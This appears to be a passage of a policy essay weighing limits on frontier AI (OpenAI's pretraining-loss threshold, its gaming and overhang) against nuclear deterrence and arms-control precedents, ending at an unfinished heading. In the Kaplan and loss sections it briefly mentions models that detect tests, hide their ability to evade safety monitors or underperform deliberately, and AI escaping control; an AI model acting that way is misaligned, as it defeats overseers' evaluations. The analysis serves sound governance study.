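*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The best fit puts the change in February 2026.

If developers agreed on a series of limits 0.05 apart, the time between them would be:

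- at the old rate, 0.05 / 0.022 = 2.3 years, or about 27 months
- at the new rate, 0.05 / 0.156 = 0.32 years, or about 4 months.

Researchers might well develop a new way of monitoring models if they had 27 months before anyone reached the next limit. They probably would not in four months, so companies would have to stop and wait, perhaps without knowing for how long. The same limits would then cost companies much more to keep, and developers would have more reason to ask for looser ones.

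The new rate is uncertain because it rests on few models. METR now estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. If the old rate stays at 0.022, the time between limits would be about three to seven months. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

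The acceleration may also be partly temporary. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw suggests that this happened because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that it then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, both of METR's rates are misleading. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to about autumn 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, or roughly 0.043 a year. At that rate, limits set 0.05 apart would be about 14 months apart.

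Anthropic's figures give gw's explanation some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before. A stall at OpenAI would explain that difference, but not why Anthropic's loss also fell faster.

Capability scores have not tracked loss. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The loss shows a break in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's does. Three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use longer answers. If so, a model could score much higher on benchmarks without predicting text any better.

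### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan used OpenAI's own losses to show how far the two measures can diverge. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The losses of the first three models are all between 0.902 and 0.904. The large gains from GPT-4o to o3 came mainly from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so hardly affects the loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

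A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan describes loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", so a high loss is poor evidence that a model is weak. This is a serious defect in a limit, because a regulator needs assurance that a permitted model is not too capable.

The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. According to the online notes *Epoch AI* and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models can get comparable scores without taking all the same tests. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate its scores or compare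 them directly with Epoch AI's public ones.

Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit:

- It misses much of what makes models capable.
- Developers could easily game it.
- It would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The third drawback could make a limit on loss harmful as well as incomplete. A developer at the limit could train a smaller base model and then use much heavier reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

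But Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he named progress outside pretraining as one of the challenges. Kaplan's figures are therefore a decisive argument against a limit on loss alone, but nobody at OpenAI had clearly proposed one. They don't show that loss would be useless as one of several measures.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would verify the results. The last two measures more directly address Kaplan's fear of recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but they are harder to trust. A model that detects signs of a test may hide its ability to evade monitors, and the companies hold most of the evidence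 on research speed.

Loss has two advantages over these alternatives. Developers can forecast it, so a company could often tell before a training run that the model would cross the limit. Testers also calculate it from the probabilities a model assigns to existing text, without asking the model to attempt a task. There is therefore less concern that the model will deliberately underperform, although its developer can still interfere.

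### Gaming a limit on loss

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, considered a simple version of OpenAI's idea in which no company trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude that this would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development.

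Their example of gaming is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to tokens that appear in the test text.

A developer could do the same thing less conspicuously. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a million to certain tokens that make up 1% of the test text. Each of those tokens now has a loss of −ln(0.000001) = 13.8. The average loss rises to 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 13.8 = 0.83, so the model appears weaker than one with a loss of 0.76. The developer could later restore the model's ability to predict those tokens with a little extra training.

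Larsen and colleagues expect competent auditors to catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data and briefly training the model to bring out hidden ability. They consider cases without obvious cheating harder. For ordinary technical reasons, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once or change how it divides text into tokens, which would also raise the measured loss.

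Anthropic's models already use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim notes, and this lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one model divides the passage into 110 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.91 and 0.67. The second figure is below the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities.

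This problem is easy to solve by dividing each model's loss by the number of characters, which gives 0.25 for both. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was not hard and that they had not made a specific proposal. Differences in the test text matter more. Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own data, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two curves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily put together a common test set.

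### Overhang

An overhang is progress that builds up unused during a limit and allows a sudden jump when the limit ends. A limit on loss would create an overhang because it restricts the models companies can train but leaves researchers free to find better training methods.

Suppose companies stop at a loss of 0.76 for a year, while research continues to lower the achievable loss by 0.156 a year. When the limit ends, the next model could reach about 0.60. If the next three limits were meant to be 0.71, 0.66 and 0.61, developers could pass them all in one training run. The jump would probably be smaller, because researchers couldn't test their methods in full-sized models during the pause.

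In this extreme case, the limit would not delay the model at 0.60. Safety researchers would get an extra year with models at 0.76, but no experience with the ones in between. Someone could also steal the unused methods and give them to a developer outside the agreement, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit. They argue that an overhang makes the limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that companies could avoid a jump by lifting the limit gradually or keeping it. Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For example, companies that move computing power away from research can later move it back. A limit on loss creates slightly less overhang than one on general capability because companies can keep improving their models after pretraining.

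That freedom also leaves a large gap in the proposal. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough that reinforcement learning alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably build still more capable AI without crossing the limit. They see this as a reason to add further limits, and hope a first, imperfect standard would make those easier to agree on. They want a third party to judge compliance, and would much prefer a version of the proposal that also restricted research on pretraining methods.

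In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, the AI policy writer Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it is fundamentally mistaken to slow AI by forbidding models that are too capable, partly because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. The same objection applies to OpenAI's second principle. If no one can demonstrate sufficient safeguards, companies will either keep a limit they describe as temporary forever or, more likely, eventually lift it without the evidence.

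### Whether "smarter than people" names one quantity

A limit on how smart AI may become relative to people requires a way to measure how much smarter a system is. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that this is impossible because intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, far more than a person could manage, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people.

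One reply comes from the study of human intelligence. In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers have found the same pattern across many kinds of mental test. A single score can therefore summarise a good deal about a person's mental abilities. AI benchmark scores also tend to rise together, which is why one index can combine them. But developers can train a model heavily on one skill, so a model that is good at one thing may not be good at others, as a person tends to be.

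Kelly's claim is also too strong at the extreme. A system that outperformed every human at every mental task would be smarter than people however one weighted the tasks. Limits short of that extreme are harder to define. Suppose the best human scores 100 on each of three abilities, and two AI systems score as follows:

| System | Mathematics | Hacking | Persuasion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
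| A | 200 | 160 | 90 | 150 |
| B | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |

A limit at an average of 140 would forbid system A and allow system B. But only B is more persuasive than any human, which might make it harder to control. If negotiators gave persuasion two thirds of the weight and divided the rest equally, A would score 120 and B 130, so B would count as the smarter system. Similarly, the ranking of GPT-4.5 and o3 reverses depending on whether they are compared by loss or by the capability index.

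Another problem with perplexity as a measure "relative to people" is that it doesn't show how far a model exceeds human ability. An IQ score compares a person with a population whose average is set at 100, whereas a loss of 0.70 only shows how a model compares with other models. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that humans were consistently worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time. AI passed people on this measure years before it could do most of their work.

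Andrew O'Shei, a blogger, raises the related objection in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026) that a model's skill at predicting text doesn't show what an agent will do with access to real systems. He would base limits on whether models complete tasks, stay within their permissions and behave safely in isolated environments. Such tests would be more informative about known dangers, but Pachocki wants a general measure because the next dangerous ability may be one that nobody has thought to test.

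Negotiators could avoid the question of overall intelligence by setting a separate level for each ability they fear, such as deception or AI research. They would then need a general measure only to catch models that might have unexpected abilities, and a rough one might be enough.

### Whether states could use a company's measure

Altman linked OpenAI's proposal to the White House Accords, under which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards. An agreement between states would need a measure that governments accept even if they trust neither OpenAI nor one another. OpenAI's current test could not meet this requirement because its text comes from the company's private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

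States would need a neutral body to keep the test text secret, since a model trained on it would get an artificially low loss. They would also have to agree on what the text contained, because a test based on English-language code might understate the ability of a model trained mainly on Chinese text. Inspectors would need access to the base model, or at least to the probabilities it assigns, before the company turned it into a product.

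Companies might resist giving that access. Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's losses "took some consideration" because it shows competitors where the company stands. A government that considers its best models a military advantage would have more to lose. It might also learn that a rival was closer than it had thought, and speed up its own development.

A treaty based on loss could quickly become outdated too. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that larger-scale pretraining makes models more capable, just as companies were turning to other methods. OpenAI's flat losses from that period support his claim, but pretraining began to improve rapidly again in 2026. Companies can revise a shared standard within weeks, while states often take years to amend a treaty.

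Because a low loss is good evidence of ability, governments could still require independent testing of any model whose loss is below a set figure. They could not safely exempt models above that figure, as o3 shows, so they would still need to test the finished systems.

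## Nuclear deterrence as a precedent

Even if states could measure AI capability well, each would need a reason to stay below an agreed threshold. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war partly through deterrence, with each threatening a response that would make an attack not worth launching. Some strategists want to use threats to enforce a limit on AI too. The Cold War may also offer a more modest lesson, that two enemies can come to treat the same danger as a priority.

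### How mutual assured destruction works

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two rivals can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise nuclear attack, so neither can gain by striking first. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability.

The superpowers reached this position in stages, which Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. In the 1940s and 1950s, the United States aimed to preserve its lead in nuclear weapons. States then began building forces that could survive a first strike, and by the early 1960s much of the American advantage had gone. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, quantified "assured destruction" as the ability the United States should retain, after absorbing a Soviet attack, to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population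 and destroy half of Soviet industry.

A threat of retaliation deters an attack if

probability of retaliation × loss from retaliation > gain from attacking

Suppose a state would gain 100 from a first strike and lose 10,000 if the victim retaliated. Any chance of retaliation above 1% is enough to deter it. Nuclear threats can therefore work even when the other side suspects they may be a bluff.

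The victim's weapons must be able to survive an attack, so nuclear states hide them in submarines and on mobile launchers. If an attacker has to destroy 100 separate weapons and has a 99% chance with each, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker also can't rehearse the operation under real conditions, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

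The victim also has to notice the attack and know who launched it. Satellites and radar can detect missiles in flight, but they are sometimes wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A state whose weapons can survive an attack has time to check a warning before it responds.

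Finally, the attacker has to believe the threat. It may doubt that the victim would retaliate, because retaliating would not bring back the victim's cities. But the possible loss is so large that even a doubtful threat can deter. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can prevail over a stronger opponent. Nuclear states therefore still have crises, which can be extremely dangerous.

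### How avoiding nuclear war became a shared priority

The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the military had so far existed mainly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them" (quoted in an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point). Governments took much longer to reach that view.

The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union closer to nuclear war. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. The United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300. Only a few dozen Soviet missiles could reach America from Soviet soil, but those were enough to make war unacceptable to Kennedy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles from Cuba in return for a public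 promise not to invade the island and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the president had put the odds of war at between one in three and even. American planners did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, so the invasion that some of Kennedy's advisers wanted could have started a nuclear war.

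Within eight months, the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications line for emergencies. In 1973 they declared that removing the danger of nuclear war was "an objective of their policies". Neither government trusted the other, and both kept building weapons.

President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. In November 1985, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev jointly stated in Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Both could accept the sentence because a nuclear war would destroy their own countries, whoever started it. The world's nuclear stockpile nevertheless peaked a year later at about 70,000 warheads. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States repeated the statement in January 2022. Less than two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats to deter other countries from intervening.

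### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed a form of deterrence for AI called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states respond to a rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" by sabotaging the project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

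Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) gives "intelligence recursion" as its main example of such a bid. This is their term for fully automated recursive self-improvement, which they distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. The danger to a rival comes from the capability gap between the two countries rather than from any absolute level. A lead of a few months might matter little at the current pace but could become overwhelming if automated research greatly accelerated progress.

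A rival would have reason to act whether or not the leading state kept control of its AI. If it kept control, it might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, the AI could threaten every country. The possible responses form an escalation ladder, which runs from spying and covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI infrastructure to wider hostilities. Starting at the bottom gives the target a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether milder measures work, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that favours halting frontier AI development.)

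Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that this already describes the situation, because states have both the motive and the means. Spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks is routine work for intelligence agencies. Frontier AI depends on large data centres that developers can't easily hide or put underground, and on a fragile supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax. States could threaten sabotage without signing anything, but the proposal includes measures to make the arrangement more stable:

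- telling rivals which projects would provoke a response, and how severe it would be
- building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people
- distinguishing dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services
- introducing inspections and other forms of verification.

The claim that MAIM is the default is a prediction, separate from the recommendation to adopt these measures. Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three steps in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three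 is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. These probabilities are one researcher's guesses.

There is little public evidence for the prediction that states will threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects. In April 2025, MIRI asked why states were not already doing so, beyond restricting chip exports. In September 2026, after much further progress in AI, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents. However, successful covert sabotage might never become public.

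### MAD and MAIM condition by condition

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that made MAD work and compare MAIM with MAD on each. The table summarises their comparison.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | A launch is unmistakable | Progress is gradual, with no obvious point for a response |
| Visibility | The victim can see missiles coming | A project may be hidden, or its abilities hard to judge |
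| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI-assisted attacks may be hard to trace |
| Ability to respond | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether defences would survive an AI-enabled attack |
| Effective response | Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, or developers may rebuild |
| Control | Warheads do not launch themselves | An AI system may escape control |
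| Shared understanding | Both sides know the consequences | Governments have not adopted MAIM's rules |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. A developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. This answers the attribution objection well, but a state relying on sabotage has to recognise the danger in time, whereas a retaliating state can wait until the missiles have landed.

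### Whether rivals can see a threshold coming

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in secret in August 1949. American and British weather aircraft revealed the test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe it until they saw more evidence. The Modern War Institute article argues that intelligence agencies are unlikely to have a comparable way to detect superintelligence.

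Spies can count chips and data centres, but Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that new algorithms may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. Arnold worries that a state might attack a harmless project, or miss a real bid for dominance until it was too late.

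Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival makes a bid for dominance in a given year. An intelligence agency detects 90% of real bids but raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. The chance of a correct alarm in a given year is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%. About two out of three alarms would be false, even though the agency is right 90% of the time.

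Companies often can't tell how capable their own models are, so a foreign agency could easily make more errors. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state must be able to monitor a limit before it can credibly threaten to enforce it.

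MIRI would instead set limits at an earlier stage, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could detect a breach of these limits much more easily, but the restrictions would be much broader because they would also block AI projects that posed no danger.

### What sabotage can deter

Nuclear retaliation leaves an attacker far worse off than if it had done nothing, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. Sabotage mainly prevents a state from getting what it wanted, which they call deterrence by denial.

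Denial needs a much higher chance of success. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 1,000 and spends 50 on an attempt to build it. If sabotage stops the project, the state loses only the 50. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 50 / 1,000 = 5%, so rivals need at least a 95% chance of stopping it to deter the state. In the nuclear example, a 1% chance of retaliation was enough.

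Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that obeys the threat gives up its project, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack if it ignored the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue. Protecting the project would take money and time, and rivals could tie their threats to the riskiest methods, which would encourage the state to choose safer ones. This is a reasonable case that MAIM could slow a project down, but that is much less than assured malfunction.

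States could threaten more than the loss of the project, but the target can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be more dangerous than a cyberattack. The more a state escalates, the more its target's nuclear weapons deter it from going further. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND also doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

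Mazarr's main objection is that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Deterrence between the superpowers was stable because, although their cities were vulnerable, enough of their weapons would survive a first strike for them to retaliate. Under MAIM, the AI projects that might give a state its power must stay vulnerable, so a state can gain by acting first.

He proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting their infrastructure and preparing society for smaller AI disasters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. These plans would make war over AI less tempting, but neither would stop a developer from crossing a capability threshold. Frelinger and Mueller say explicitly that their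 plan does not restrict the pace of progress.

MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security, because a company that protects its weights from criminals also makes them harder for foreign spies to reach. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might want American companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. But at least one leading company, Anthropic, has just delayed a training run mainly to improve security and alignment.

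### Unclear lines and early attacks

A state that doesn't know exactly at what point its rival will respond may stay well short of that point. It may also advance in steps too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. Salami slicing is especially easy with automated AI research, because AI already does part of the work and its share can grow a little with every model.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague a limit, but argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No rival has tested this threat by shutting down the US power grid. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, agrees that a precise line can let an opponent approach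 it safely.

The comparison with attacks on the power grid is limited. Everyone recognises such an attack as hostile, and a state gives up little by never launching one. Training a more capable model is normal business, and the company doing it may not know that a foreign government considers it a threat.

Uncertainty could also lead a state to attack early. Arnold describes a spiral in which a state expects its rival to attack, decides it would lose by waiting, and attacks first. The rival can reason the same way. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Secure nuclear forces weaken this pressure because a state that waits can still retaliate, while under MAIM a state that waits too long may lose its chance to respond.

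Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They see the ladder, talks and inspections as ways to reduce it. They are right that a frightened government might attack whether or not anyone had named the strategy. But their measures require governments to cooperate, and governments that can agree on inspections and limits may not need much sabotage.

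### A race with one winner

*The Nuclear Fallacy*, published in January 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the nuclear comparison altogether. It argues that whoever builds AGI first gains an almost permanent advantage, so rivals race instead of settling into a stalemate. Each side then has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. The article calls this the "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is dangerous but fear losing the race more. Because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gains the advantage, it concludes that "the rational move is to ignore the risk".

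A state loses everything in an extinction, even if other states are destroyed too. Ignoring that risk makes sense only if its rival will race regardless, so that holding back would barely reduce the danger. If the rival would also stop, both have a strong reason to agree to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja, writing four months earlier, also assumed that the stakes were close to total. They reached a different conclusion because, in their account, the losing side can sabotage the leader instead of racing or surrendering. The disagreement depends largely on whether sabotage works. If it usually fails, a winner-takes-all race looks much more like the one the Lowy Institute describes.

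Fearon challenges the assumption that there would be a single winner. A state with superintelligence would still have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or build an almost perfect defence. The rival could respond by deploying more decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or even moving submarines into large inland lakes. If Fearon is right, the nuclear stalemate would survive, and a country that fell behind in AI would have less reason to race recklessly or to attack.

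Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might still attack out of fear of a superweapon that could never work. Nuclear weapons also can't deter an AI system that nobody controls. Supporters of a capability threshold worry most about that danger, but Fearon does not take a position on it.

### Enforcement and shared priorities

Nuclear deterrence is a poor model for enforcing limits on AI. It is unclear what should trigger a response, rivals can easily misjudge each other's progress, and sabotage is more likely to delay a project than to stop it. A threat could still support an agreement that defined a breach precisely and let inspectors look for one. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification. Enforcement would then depend mainly on the agreement and the inspections.

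The evidence that enemies can share a priority is stronger. Kennedy and Khrushchev did not need to trust each other to see that a nuclear war would ruin both their countries, and Reagan and Gorbachev jointly said so while their armed forces continued to prepare for one. The risk of losing control of AI could create a similar common interest, perhaps a more direct one. A nuclear attacker suffers because the victim retaliates, but an AI system that escaped control could harm the country that built it even if no one retaliated.

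Nuclear deterrence differs from AI red lines mainly in how firmly leaders believe in the danger. By 1962, leaders knew what nuclear weapons had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and which act would start a nuclear war. Nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control of AI, and governments don't know at what capability it would become likely. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups that were uncertain where the threshold for catastrophe lay agreed on targets and then missed them.

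The United States and China have both said that humans should keep control of AI, but neither has specified which systems that rules out. Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" was much clearer, but it did not remove any warheads. The superpowers needed treaties with limits that each side could check to do that.

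## Nuclear arms control as a precedent

The first attempt to put nuclear weapons under international limits came ten months after Hiroshima and failed. It would have required far more of states than they have ever agreed to since. Later agreements required less, but they used numbers that instruments or inspectors could check, such as 150 kilotons, 8 kilograms and 20%. Each number took years of technical and political work, some of which has no obvious equivalent for AI.

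### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the United Nations set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. American officials asked a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to design a system of control. The panel concluded in March that inspections would not be enough. It wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that no state would gain a large head start if the system collapsed. It would also do its own research. As Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, the panel thought a body concerned only with enforcement would not know enough to recognise new threats.

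Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American version to the commission on 14 June, beginning, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). His version left mining and refining to private companies and added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. A survey of Soviet uranium would come early in the process, and the United States would give up its bombs at the end.

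Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all of them within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any sign of changing its position over the next six months. On 31 December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice defeated it.

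Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Whichever side disarmed or opened up first would have been vulnerable if the other then backed out. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking to see both at the start. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have let it identify Soviet targets to bomb. Stalin had in any case already committed to building a weapon.

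American support was weak too. The United States was sending its soldiers home from Europe and wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army. Many officials also expected the American monopoly to last. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

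Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, but they think a balanced bargain would have been easier between equals. AI looks more promising on this point. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a much smaller advantage than being the only country with the bomb. But openness still conflicts with security, because an inspector who knows a data centre well enough to certify it also knows a good deal that would help a thief or a saboteur.

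### The Threshold Test Ban

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The 150-kiloton limit came out of a hurried negotiation. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that the Pentagon insisted on at least 150, so he raised the offer. Seismologists could have monitored any of the three limits, but the highest interfered least with American weapons development.

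The limit also did not take effect until 1976. Before then, both countries could test their next generation of large warheads, and the United States tested some at two to seven times the limit. An AI threshold with a distant start date would encourage a similar rush to exceed it before it applied.

#### Estimating yield from seismic waves

An underground explosion sends out waves that seismometers can record thousands of kilometres away. Analysts measure the height of the first waves to arrive, correct for distance and take the logarithm, which gives a magnitude like that of an earthquake. They then convert magnitude into yield using a formula they get by plotting earlier explosions of known yield.

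American analysts knew the yields of tests in Nevada, where unusually hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on cold, solid rock that transmits seismic waves well, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there.

The US government kept its own constants secret, but the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives formulas for both sites. W is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithms are to base 10:

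Nevada: magnitude = 3.87 + 0.86 log W

East Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.77 log W

Suppose the Soviet Union explodes a 100-kiloton bomb in Kazakhstan, well within the limit. Since log 100 = 2, the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.77 × 2 = 5.99. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula gets log W = (5.99 − 3.87) / 0.86 = 2.47, which is a yield of about 290 kilotons, nearly twice the limit.

| True yield in Kazakhstan | Magnitude | Yield according to the Nevada formula |
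|---|---|---|
| 50 kilotons | 5.76 | about 157 kilotons |
| 100 kilotons | 5.99 | about 290 kilotons |
| 150 kilotons | 6.13 | about 420 kilotons |

With the Nevada formula, every Soviet test above about 48 kilotons would have looked like a breach.

#### The accusations

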